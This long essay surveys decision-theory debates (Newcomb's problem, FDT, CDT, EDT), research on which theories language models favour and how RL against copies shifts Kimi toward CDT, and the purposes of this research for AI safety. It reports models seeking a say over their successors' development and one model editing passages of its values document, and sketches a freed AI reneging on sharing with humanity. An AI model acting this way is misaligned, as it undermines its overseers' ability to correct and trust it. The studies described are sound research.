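In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer tells a one-boxer that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the predictor had expected. The one-boxer agrees but still thinks she chose correctly. They disagree about which people to compare. Two-boxers get more than one-boxers whose opaque box held the same amount, and one-boxers are richer on average only because most of them had a full box.

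If the predictor really is just rewarding irrationality, it seems that another predictor could reward what one-boxers consider irrational. Lewis tried to construct such a case and found that he couldn't. Suppose the new predictor leaves a million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational, and that everyone knows this. There are three possibilities:

- EDT counts taking one box as irrational. Then one-boxers almost always find the million, so EDT recommends taking one box.
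- EDT counts taking both as irrational. Then two-boxers almost always find the million, so EDT recommends taking both.
- EDT rates the two choices equally. Then the predictor never leaves a million, and taking both is better by $1,000.

By EDT's standard, a choice is rational if people expect it to come with a large enough prize, so no predictor can give such a prize for an irrational choice unless the prize is a surprise. Lewis therefore called the dispute a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and one-boxers can consistently deny that this happens except by surprise. Schwarz agrees in *Poor one-boxers* that it is hard to think of a set-up that rewards two-boxers instead.

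Yudkowsky and Soares think they can resolve this disagreement. They accept that someone could invent a problem to reward almost any bad rule, such as always taking the alphabetically first option. But we know the alphabetical rule is bad, because it gives terrible advice in nearly every other problem. We have no such independent evidence against a theory that takes one box and also chews the gum, so calling its success a reward for irrationality assumes what is in dispute.

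They also point out that CDT itself treats the two cases differently. A CDT agent accepts a binding commitment to take one box if the offer comes before the predictor has examined it. It refuses a binding commitment to avoid gum, because the commitment wouldn't change its genes. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the two problems differ in structure, although many two-boxers regard them as the same. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that taking one box is as foolish as avoiding the gum, but it doesn't show that someone who made no commitment should take one box.

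Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want your daughter to follow. They argue that if the correct theory of rationality would make her poorer, you might have to hide the textbooks from her. MacAskill replies that the answer depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope his daughter followed a different theory.

### An appointment with Death

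Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument against CDT that doesn't rely on envy of richer agents. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting there. In their version, Death has perfectly predicted where the man will be tomorrow. Survival would be worth $1,000,000 to him, and fleeing costs $1,000.

An FDT agent concludes that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed while it considers its options. If it expects to stay, it thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so it wants to flee, but once it expects to flee, it thinks Death is probably in Aleppo, so it wants to stay. Joyce suggests that the CDT agent should settle into uncertainty, where both options look equally good. With these numbers, it would give itself a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing.

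Now suppose someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Even Death can't predict how it will land, so an agent that chooses by flipping it has a 50% chance of survival. An FDT agent buys the coin. A CDT agent in Joyce's state of uncertainty refuses, even though it knows it will die without the coin. It already calculates as though Death's location were independent of its own, so the coin seems to add nothing.

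In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper built around the same story, Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein argue that both standard theories face fatal counterexamples and present FDT as a way to avoid them. Levinstein does not hold FDT, according to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a long blog post against the theory. Schwarz says most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets cases like the random coin wrong. But the coin case seems a stronger objection to CDT than the argument from self-endorsement, because the agent's own beliefs imply that the coin would give it a chance of living, yet the way it uses those beliefs gives that chance no value.

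### Can self-endorsement settle the matter?

Even if CDT and EDT fail the test, a theory that passes it may still be a bad one. For example, an agent would never replace a rule that told it to refuse every change to its decision procedure and otherwise take the alphabetically first option. The same is true of any absurd rule with a clause forbidding change.

We also can't use the test to choose between more sensible theories. Son-of-CDT and UDT both seem stable, yet they differ on how to act when facing any predictor that scanned the agent before the agent rewrote itself. We would need some other standard, such as which theory earns more, and that leads back to the argument about riches.

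We also can't require a theory to endorse itself in every situation. Parfit imagined a universe ruled by Satan, who knows which theory of rationality is best and ensures that believing it has bad effects by that theory's own standards. Whatever the best theory is, it would then advise people to stop believing it, but this wouldn't make any other theory true.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that Satan's universe is unfair, and they claim only that FDT is stable in fair problems. But Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), doubts that the two sides can agree on which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair only if the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour. A causal decision theorist can object that the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. A defender of EDT might prefer a definition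 based on evidence. Schwarz knows of no neutral definition under which FDT does best in every fair problem.

Failing the test can still be a useful warning, depending on what in the environment leads the theory to recommend its own replacement. If someone punishes agents simply for using the theory, we learn nothing from the failure. If someone only predicts what the agent will do, the failure shows that the agent's choices at one time conflict with the plans it would have made earlier. The two sides disagree about whether the choices or the plans are at fault.

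### Bomb

MacAskill thinks we should blame the plans. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, if you know exactly what each option will get you, you should choose the one that gets you the most. FDT violates this principle, as he shows with the following case.

There are two open boxes, and you have to take one. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you. If she predicted you would take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise she put nothing in it. She wrote a note saying she expected you to take the right box. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

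CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb. If your procedure's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have produced "left" too, so there would have been no bomb and you would have saved $100. The policy of taking the left box has only a one in 10²⁴ chance of killing you, so FDT recommends it unless you consider burning to death at least as bad as losing $10²⁶.

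In a comment below MacAskill's essay, Demski uses UDT to defend taking the left box. He argues that the problem's description includes the odds of getting into it, and that an agent that takes the left box does better by those odds. He thinks a decision problem should always come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the ways the problem might turn out. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) makes the related complaint that critics forget the agent and the predictor depend on the same procedure.

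Another commenter noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw an empty left box, then the prediction depended on what you would do when there was no bomb. What you do on seeing a bomb doesn't affect that prediction, so UDT recommends the right box. The objection works only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

Even with that detail added, the case is hard to accept, because you can see the bomb and the other people who might have saved $100 don't exist. But Guaranteed Payoffs has a drawback too. Suppose a reliable predictor who blackmails only those who will pay has threatened to ruin you unless you hand over $1. The principle requires you to pay, even though, as in the earlier blackmail cases, you would have wanted to commit beforehand to refusing. So in problems like this, a theory that takes account of the effects of commitments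 can't both satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs and endorse itself.

Schwarz considers the same kind of blackmail and calls it insane not to pay the dollar. He adds that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their view from premises the other side would accept.

### Does FDT do better even by its own standard?

Schwarz describes another case, in which a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable.

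A reader replied that the case is impossible because it requires an endless line of ancestors who all made the same choice for the same reason. Schwarz answered that he had meant the father's choice to be only probably the same. In that version, he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better.

This case is awkward for anyone who supports FDT on the grounds that it brings good results. In the blackmail case, an agent's disposition to refuse payment protects it from threats, but the man's disposition here protects nobody because his father has already made his choice. An engineer choosing the man's decision theory today would pick CDT, and the man would then exist without being miserable. FDT sometimes recommends an act because of what the same decision procedure led someone else to do, even when following that procedure doesn't benefit the present agent.

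MacAskill raises a different problem, in which a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor isn't running anything like your procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Yet the intuition in favour of taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked. Demski suggested that a follower of FDT could accept taking both boxes in this case, but MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's original appeal.

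FDT also needs a line between predicting a choice and merely being correlated with it. Imagine a gene that affects both how many boxes people take and whether the money is there. Under FDT, this link doesn't affect what you should do, just as in the gum case. But if an agent reads the gene, fills the boxes accordingly, and is sophisticated enough to count as predicting your choice, FDT recommends taking one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny increase in the agent's sophistication could change what you ought to do.

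He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign only where ours shows none. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator is computing something different. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators are doing the same sum in different notation. The machinery doesn't determine which description is right. If we allow any consistent translation, some process in the American economy might count as running your procedure, and under FDT you would have to consider how your choice affects the economy. Demski replies that other theories have similar difficulties when an agent is a program that can prove things about its own actions. That may be true, but without a way to determine which systems run the same procedure, FDT can't be applied even to Newcomb's problem.

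### Predictors that could exist

The statistician Radford Neal thinks the debate has gone on for 57 years because people haven't asked how the predictor works. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes predictors that someone could build today. They don't need to be very accurate, since EDT and CDT disagree even about a predictor that is right only 60% of the time.

Neal's predictors sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and look up what people in each category have usually done. But in an example from other philosophers, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy student, learns that she is, and leaves the box empty. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about its contents,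 so EDT also recommends taking both.

In a proper Newcomb problem, nothing the participant knows about herself may change how likely the prediction is to be right, given her choice. Neal tries to repair the story by making the participant a new student who hasn't heard what the others think. But if she used to work in military intelligence, she may suspect that she isn't a typical philosophy student and that the predictor's record says little about her. Neal then argues that some category schemes do meet the condition, and that in these cases it is rational to take both boxes, because the predictor has looked up a few facts about you that your choice won't change.

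This is a good argument against EDT, but it has less force against FDT, which on MacAskill's reading would take both boxes here too. It also weakens the self-endorsement argument against CDT. If the predictor uses only your age, education and blood pressure, changing your decision procedure won't change the prediction, so a CDT agent facing this predictor has no reason to replace CDT.

Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction of a person would require simulating their thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious, and you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation or the real participant. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the million to go into the real box. CDT therefore recommends taking one box if you care about the real participant's money and think there is more than about a 0.1% chance that you are the simulation.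 If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, you may do best to choose at random. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raises two objections to this use of simulations. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't the simulation. Second, a selfish simulation would have no reason to care how much money someone else gets.

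Neal's standard Newcomb problem is about people, and he calls simulating their thoughts "fantastic", but simulating software is ordinary. However, as in retro blackmail, someone might predict what a program will do by analysing its code without running it. A CDT program would then still take both boxes and find one of them empty.

### Judging acts and building agents

MacAskill suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, while the arguments for FDT mostly concern which decision procedure would serve an agent best. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

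On this view we don't need a new decision theory, because we can use CDT to judge anything that has effects, including acts, characters and computer programs. MacAskill calls this global causal decision theory. It might imply that defecting is the right act in a particular prisoner's dilemma, and also that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Both can be true if other people can tell what sort of person you are and treat you accordingly.

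Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this division of labour, since they present FDT as a principle about what it is rational to do. But the proposal explains why the argument from self-endorsement doesn't persuade causal decision theorists. They can agree that nobody should build an AI that follows CDT at every step, because building one would have worse effects than building something else.

FDT may not be the best answer to the design question either. MacAskill expects the best procedure for a real agent to be a collection of shortcuts that depends on its surroundings and computing power. Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each clone minds the other's sentence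 as much as her own. If the other stays silent, staying silent means two years in total and confessing means ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a CDT agent with these preferences can stay silent. Similarly, an agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer.

Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never comes up. AI designers would also have to give the agent preferences they might not otherwise want, and an agent proud enough to deter blackmailers would also carry out ruinous acts of defiance when someone misjudged it.

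A related proposal is to treat FDT as a theory of commitments. You could decide now to always act as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act, without claiming that each later act is rational on its own. Someone who did this would take the bomb and regard the outcome as terrible luck, but still think the commitment had been worth making. Burgess could approve of such a commitment as long as the person made it before the predictor gathered any information.

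The two sides still disagree about an agent that never had the chance to commit itself. If the predictor examined the agent's code before it first ran, Burgess's first stage ended before the agent could act. CDT then recommends taking both boxes and leaving the code as it is. FDT recommends taking one box because that is what the best commitment would have required, even if no one made it.

A similar disagreement can arise between designers. Before anyone has seen an AI's code, its designers can count later predictions about it among the effects of their design, so a designer who follows CDT and one who follows FDT would often build much the same system. But suppose two companies with similar staff and methods are each deciding whether to build an AI that cooperates with the other's, and neither can see what the other is doing. The CDT designer treats the other company's decision as fixed,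 while the FDT designer may conclude that both companies are reasoning the same way and will reach the same answer. The two designers could then build different machines, even though both set out to answer the question about design.

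## Which decision theories do language models favour, and does training change that?

Human text and later training that rewards some answers over others shape how a language model deals with copies of itself and with predictors. Because nobody writes a decision theory into the model, researchers can only learn what it does in such cases by questioning it or giving it choices to make.

### The DTBench questions

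The main test is DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 test understanding and have agreed answers, typically by describing a situation and asking what CDT would recommend. Random guessing would get 40% of these questions right. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect model should score close to 100%.

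The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists disagree about these, so the results show how often a model's answers match EDT or CDT, not how accurate they are.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with a better understanding of decision theory agreed more often with EDT. These models seemed to have a stronger preference for EDT, rather than just being better at working out what it recommended. The researchers tested this using groups of questions about the same scenario. Even after they allowed for how well a model understood a particular scenario, its overall understanding of decision theory still helped to predict whether it would side with EDT there.

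### Newer models

Those models are long out of date, and the understanding questions have become too easy. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 repeats the attitude test on the company's recent models and finds the same pattern. Giving a model more time to think also made it better at decision theory and more inclined towards EDT.

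The correlation between understanding decision theory and rejecting CDT varies widely by developer. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and about 0.8 across all developers. If understanding alone led models to reject CDT, the correlation would be unlikely to vary this much. Anthropic may have trained its models on more text from LessWrong, where most people favour one-boxing, but nobody has tested this.

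It is also misleading to say that these models favour EDT, because EDT gives the same answer as FDT and UDT on most of the attitude questions, and the benchmark can rarely distinguish between them. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. In one of these cases, which resembles the evidential blackmail described earlier, Mythos 5 refused to pay, whereas EDT recommends paying.

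The count covers only twelve cases and relies on the model's own understanding of FDT, because no expert had labelled what the theory recommends in them. Anthropic adds that the model may have answered as it did partly because it recognised a test. But its answers fit recent models' answers to direct questions. When asked 100 times for the correct decision theory, Fable 5 chose FDT every time, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

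### Asking about Newcomb's problem directly

In an informal test in early 2026, seven models from seven companies all said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Professional philosophers are much more divided. In a 2020 survey, the largest group, about 39%, favoured taking both boxes.

The same test then changed the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. The expected values are:

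One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT and FDT now recommend taking both boxes, as CDT always did. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes. Grok 4 did much the same calculation as DeepSeek and got the same result, but stayed with one box, which none of the three theories would recommend on those figures. It may have been repeating the puzzle's well-known answer.

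Small differences in wording can also change a model's answer, so a single answer to Newcomb's problem is weak evidence of a settled view. In another informal test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore what philosophers think.

### Why training against copies can reward defection

The trend away from CDT is surprising in one respect, because there are reasons to expect training to push models towards it. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in some Newcomb-like settings, systems that learn the value of each action and explore enough can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a language model trained in such a setting would also come to favour CDT in abstract discussion.

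*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, tested this on Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-round prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another copy of Kimi reading the same prompt. In one, two market traders each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the points depend on whether the poems mention a river. The prompts avoided words like "prisoner", "defect" and "Newcomb", but Kimi still reliably recognised the problem.

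Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points (10 in some prompts) and the other loses 1. At each training step, the researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by the average number of points it would get against the other 15. Training then made Kimi more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to give those that scored below it.

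A group of four answers is enough to show what this does:

| Answers in the group | Each cooperator's score | Each defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cooperate | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 3 cooperate, 1 defects | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 cooperate, 2 defect | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 cooperates, 3 defect | −1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 defect | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With three cooperators and one defector, for instance, each cooperator meets two others and the defector, so it scores (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The defector meets three cooperators and scores 2. The group average is 0.75, so training reinforces the defection and discourages the cooperation. The same happens in every mixed group, because a defector always scores 1.67 more than a cooperator in the same group. Yet the group average falls with each extra defection, from 1 when all cooperate to 0 when all defect.

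Training never corrects this, because it compares each answer only with others in the same group. Whether all four copies cooperate or all four defect, each answer's score equals the group average, so training changes nothing, even though every copy is worse off when all defect. Each answer is scored with the other answers held fixed, just as a CDT agent treats its copy's choice as fixed.

The researchers scored every answer against all the others so that rewards wouldn't depend on lucky pairings. If they had paired answers at random, a group of two cooperators and two defectors might have split into a cooperating pair with 1 point each and a defecting pair with 0, and training would have rewarded cooperation in that round. They expect the scoring method to affect only the speed and stability of learning.

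Defecting in these games would not prove that Kimi had adopted CDT, because an EDT agent might defect too. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose the model has no idea how likely it is to cooperate, and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would expect its copy to cooperate with a probability of 2/3. If it learned that it had defected, it would expect this with a probability of 1/3. The expected points are:

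Cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

Defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

EDT recommends defecting unless the model thinks it is the kind of system that either nearly always cooperates or nearly always defects, but doesn't know which. To find out whether Kimi's view of decision theory had changed, the researchers had to ask it about other things.

### What changed in Kimi

Training ran for 70 steps, by which time Kimi's behaviour had settled. In a sample from the first step, Kimi wavered on the market traders problem before holding its price, because its copy would do the same. In a sample from the last step, it again recognised that the other trader was a copy, but slashed its price because that paid more whatever the other trader did.

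The change extended well beyond the games. When the researchers asked Kimi which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from agreeing with neither to agreeing with CDT. Kimi switched to CDT on about 32% of the questions where it had agreed only with EDT.

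Only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if others do too), and 3 were abstract. This variety suggests that Kimi had learned something more general than "defect in this kind of game". After training it still got just under 90% of the understanding questions right, so its answers probably didn't come from confusion about what the theories recommend.

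But the change in Kimi's answers depended on how the researchers worded the question. Before training, none of its answers called it irrational to cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards 18 of 20 did. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the site's users that cooperation is rational.

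One DTBench question mentions a 2013 survey in which LessWrong users favoured one-boxing by about nine to one, then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8% of about 1,000 answers before training and 25.4% of about 1,000 afterwards. This question is not among the 24 counted as changed, because Kimi's first answer after training happened to be EDT. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal a shift that one answer per question misses.

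### How far the result extends

The experiment shows that training can have this effect, but not that it has done so in any released model. The researchers used one model and designed the games to produce the effect with as little training as possible. They think developers are very unlikely to train a model on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. Other training that involves several agents might push in the same direction, probably less strongly and less consistently, but developers may do far more of it than the experiment's 70 steps. Later training aimed at a particular decision theory might easily reverse the change. Nobody has a good estimate of the overall effect.

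The researchers suggest a defence that they have not tested. Developers could train or instruct a model to follow the policy it would selfishly want every copy in its position to follow. Such a model would always cooperate in the games where a lone defector gets 2 points, so training would have no defections to reinforce.

This would fail if a lone defector got more, for example 4 points. If every copy cooperates with probability p, each can expect:

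p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (4 − 1) = 3p − 2p²

This is highest when p is 0.75. Copies following the best shared policy would therefore defect a quarter of the time, and training would reinforce those defections. In the prompts that gave a lone defector 10 points, the best p is only about 0.56. A developer might instead tell the model to reason by CDT during such games, hoping it would treat this as obeying an instruction and stop when the instruction is removed. The researchers warn that this could backfire by making the model defect more often, which would give training more defections to reward.

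### Stating a theory, following it and keeping it

A model can name one decision theory as correct, make choices that fit another, and prefer a third for itself or its successor if it could choose. People can be inconsistent too, as when a causal decision theorist defends CDT in print but takes one box in Newcomb's problem out of habit. And by CDT's own standard, a machine that follows CDT should switch to another theory before it meets a predictor.

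The best evidence is about which theory models say they favour, since researchers can ask the same question hundreds of times. We have less evidence about which theory their choices fit. Most of it comes from hypothetical situations, where a choice is little more than another statement, and from games like Kimi's, where only points are at stake. We don't know whether a model that says it favours FDT would act on it while working with copies of itself on a long, real task.

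None of these studies tests whether a model would change its own decision theory, or which theory it would give a successor. One attitude question in DTBench comes close. It describes an AI assistant that notices its user's program will train another AI agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and asks whether the assistant must warn the user. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no in all four runs. The benchmark counts this as a CDT answer, but a model that rejects CDT could still answer that the assistant has no duty to raise the matter.

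Models have also expressed preferences about other features of themselves and their successors. In Hao and Ho's study, models made choices about a successor's identity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model puts more weight than earlier ones on having a say in matters such as how its successor is developed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how willing models are to edit the document that sets out their intended values. Mythos 5.1 was far more likely than any other model to edit a passage that permits unintended strategies in faulty training environments. Neither system card includes a test of decision theory.

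Researchers could test Kimi by adapting Soares and Fallenstein's example, which compares the same rewrite at two different times. They could offer Kimi a binding instruction to cooperate with its copies, in some trials before the copies exist and in others after. An agent that used CDT to choose its own decision procedure would accept the early offer and refuse the late one. A model that had only learned to repeat the arguments for CDT might treat both offers the same way.

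## Is this research for AI safety or for philosophy?

People study self-endorsing decision theories for different reasons. Some hope to design safeguards that an AI system will keep when it changes itself. Others want to understand what good reasoning is, forecast how advanced systems will deal with one another, or answer old questions about rationality and free will. A theorem that serves one of these purposes well can be nearly useless for another.

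### Safeguards that last

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport developed their theorems about trust mainly for AI safety. They want an AI to have no motive to remove a safeguard, whether by editing its own code or by manipulating the people in charge of it. Demski (2024) argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that this matters even if developers never plan to let the system modify itself. If the system would drop its safety constraints given the chance, the developers are in effect fighting it and have to make sure it never gets that chance.

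Demski and his co-authors see four uses for such theorems, depending on who has to trust whom:

| Who trusts whom | What a theorem could help with |
|---|---|
| An AI trusts later AIs | Keeping safety properties through self-modification |
| Any agent trusts its later self | Judging whether a decision theory is consistent |
| People trust an AI | Deciding which designs are safe to build |
| An AI trusts people | Leaving people free to correct the AI or shut it down |

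If an AI trusts its later self, it will keep the properties it started with, right or wrong. Demski and his co-authors therefore think it may matter even more to know when people can trust an AI. For any proposed design, they want to know whether people who built AIs that way would have reason to regret it. An AI that trusted people in the same sense would let them switch it off, without trying to persuade them either way.

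The researchers accept that their theorems are far from yielding much practical advice. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski adds that researchers could completely solve the problem for AIs with limited computing power and fully specified values, yet still learn little about when people should trust an AI. He wants to extend the theory to AIs that serve people who don't know exactly what they want, or who disagree with each other. In 2024 he knew of nobody else from the earlier research on tiling who was still working on it. MATS describes a second, more speculative line of his work, in which he guesses what advice engineers could draw from a finished theory and looks for experiments to run on systems like today's.

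### Noticing an unsound design

In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger gives a different reason on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. He says MIRI's researchers worked on counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination because these topics are confusing, and the confusion points to gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. He denies that the aim was to make sure AI systems are "decision-theoretic". He doesn't mind how an AI comes to reason well, as long as the AI is safe and its developers can see the parts that matter for safety.

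He compares the situation to building a program that reasons with probabilities. A team that had never heard of probability theory might succeed by trial and error, but it would have trouble telling which designs were promising or why one kept making the same mistake. Similarly, engineers who had never heard of retro blackmail might let a CDT system negotiate with strangers who had a copy of its original code.

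This kind of understanding doesn't require a final theory. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Demski, who doesn't think there is a true decision theory "out there in the world". He works on the subject because AI safety seems fairly hopeless to him while people are still so confused about agency and rationality.

In a 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky, Michael Cohen was more than 99% sure that an aligned superintelligence that started out with CDT would turn out well. He thought the first system that powerful could prevent anyone from building a rival able to exploit it. Yudkowsky agreed that designers might be able to use CDT safely for a limited task if the system thought only about a narrow range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. But he argued that they should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the one they use, because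 otherwise they wouldn't know which restrictions were keeping the system safe. If Cohen is right about the first system, the flaws of CDT matter mostly in a world with several AIs of similar power.

### Forecasting how AIs will bargain

In such a world it would help to predict how AI systems will treat each other, and a bad decision theory can matter as much as a good one for making those predictions. Someone forecasting what a thousand copies of a CDT system will do has to study CDT, whatever they think of it as an account of rationality. Clifton and a co-author, both AI safety researchers, give two reasons for studying rational choice: to understand how powerful AI systems might behave, and to make good decisions themselves.

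Soares has used decision theory to argue against the common hope that an AI following functional decision theory (FDT) would reward the people who built it, much as an FDT agent pays the driver who rescues it from the desert. Suppose people have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips. They think there is a 50% chance that it would give humanity half the universe once free, and they release it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds better than what the next AI would offer. But they are acting on a guess, and would have released the AI whether or not it was going to share. An FDT agent would therefore keep the whole universe, since sharing would halve what it gets without making its release any more likely. The driver gets paid only because she can tell whether the agent is lying. Soares suspects that anyone who could read an AI's intentions that well could build a safe one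 instead.

It isn't clear how much new theory such forecasts need. Some sceptics think a forecaster needs to know only the basic facts about existing theories, since forecasting doesn't require finding the best one. But well-informed people still disagree about some of the basics, such as whether highly capable systems will all tend towards the same decision theory.

### Rationality for its own sake

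Dai, who invented UDT, gives safety as only one of his reasons for studying decision theory. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai (2019) wants to understand how flawed decision procedures could make an AI fail, but he is also interested in what rationality is, whether philosophy can make real progress, and puzzles such as free will. When a reader objected that many other subjects could serve these wider purposes, Dai replied that he wasn't ranking decision theory above them. He did think it more tractable than, say, telling whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience, because a decision theory has to handle many difficult cases at once, so it should be easier to see when a new one is an improvement. He admitted that the lack of clear progress in recent years counts against this.

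In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson holds that decision theory describes what a certain kind of idealised chooser does, and that this is useful because it helps explain how real people behave. He denies that its purpose is to help us make better decisions. In a 2024 talk with the same title, he describes the idealised chooser as having our information and preferences but not our computational limits. Such a chooser would never check their arithmetic, because they would never get it wrong. We should check ours, so we would do worse by imitating them.

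AI systems have computational limits too, so designers should be equally wary of treating an ideal theory as a specification. But Weatherson's view gives some support to using such a theory for forecasting, because the theory can explain what a real chooser does when its differences from the ideal chooser are small enough to ignore. A highly capable AI might be closer to the ideal than people are, at least in some situations.

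These aims lead to different research. A philosopher studying what rationality requires can assume unlimited computing power, whereas someone who wants a safeguard to last has to show that it would survive in a machine that makes mistakes. A forecaster can learn a lot from testing how Kimi treats its copies, but the results don't establish whether cooperating with a copy is rational.

Sometimes one result serves several aims. The discovery that CDT agents would turn themselves into son-of-CDT agents gives philosophers an argument to dispute. It also gives engineers reason to think that an AI may not repair its own decision theory, and forecasters reason to think that agents with the same goal may settle on different rules. Similarly, philosophers need an account of logical counterfactuals to state FDT properly, and engineers would need one to build an FDT agent.

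Safety researchers also can't avoid the philosophy by choosing whichever theory gets the best results. Clifton and his co-author argue that good results can't be the only standard of rational choice. To compare two theories by their results, we first have to decide which situations count. In MacAskill's bomb case, FDT does better on average across everything the predictor might have done, but it does much worse for the person looking at the bomb.

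### Could an AI solve decision theory for us?

Dai doubts that humans will solve decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. Any theory we come up with may have a flaw, perhaps a subtle one, that other agents could exploit. For example, an AI might lose out in a negotiation by simulating its rival for too long, which would give the rival a reason to commit to accepting only a one-sided deal. Dai therefore thinks any AI that could become superintelligent must be able to find and fix flaws in its own decision theory.

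An AI that used its current decision theory to judge each proposed repair would leave some flaws unfixed, as a CDT system does in retro blackmail. Dai wants the AI to do philosophy instead, examining the arguments for and against its theory as people do.

One reader objected that if we knew how to build such an AI, we would already have solved decision theory, since running it would give us the answer. Dai accepted this but thought that working out how to build the AI was the easier route, just as looking for a factoring algorithm is much easier than trying to factor a large number yourself. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, but nobody has a similar way to check a decision theory.

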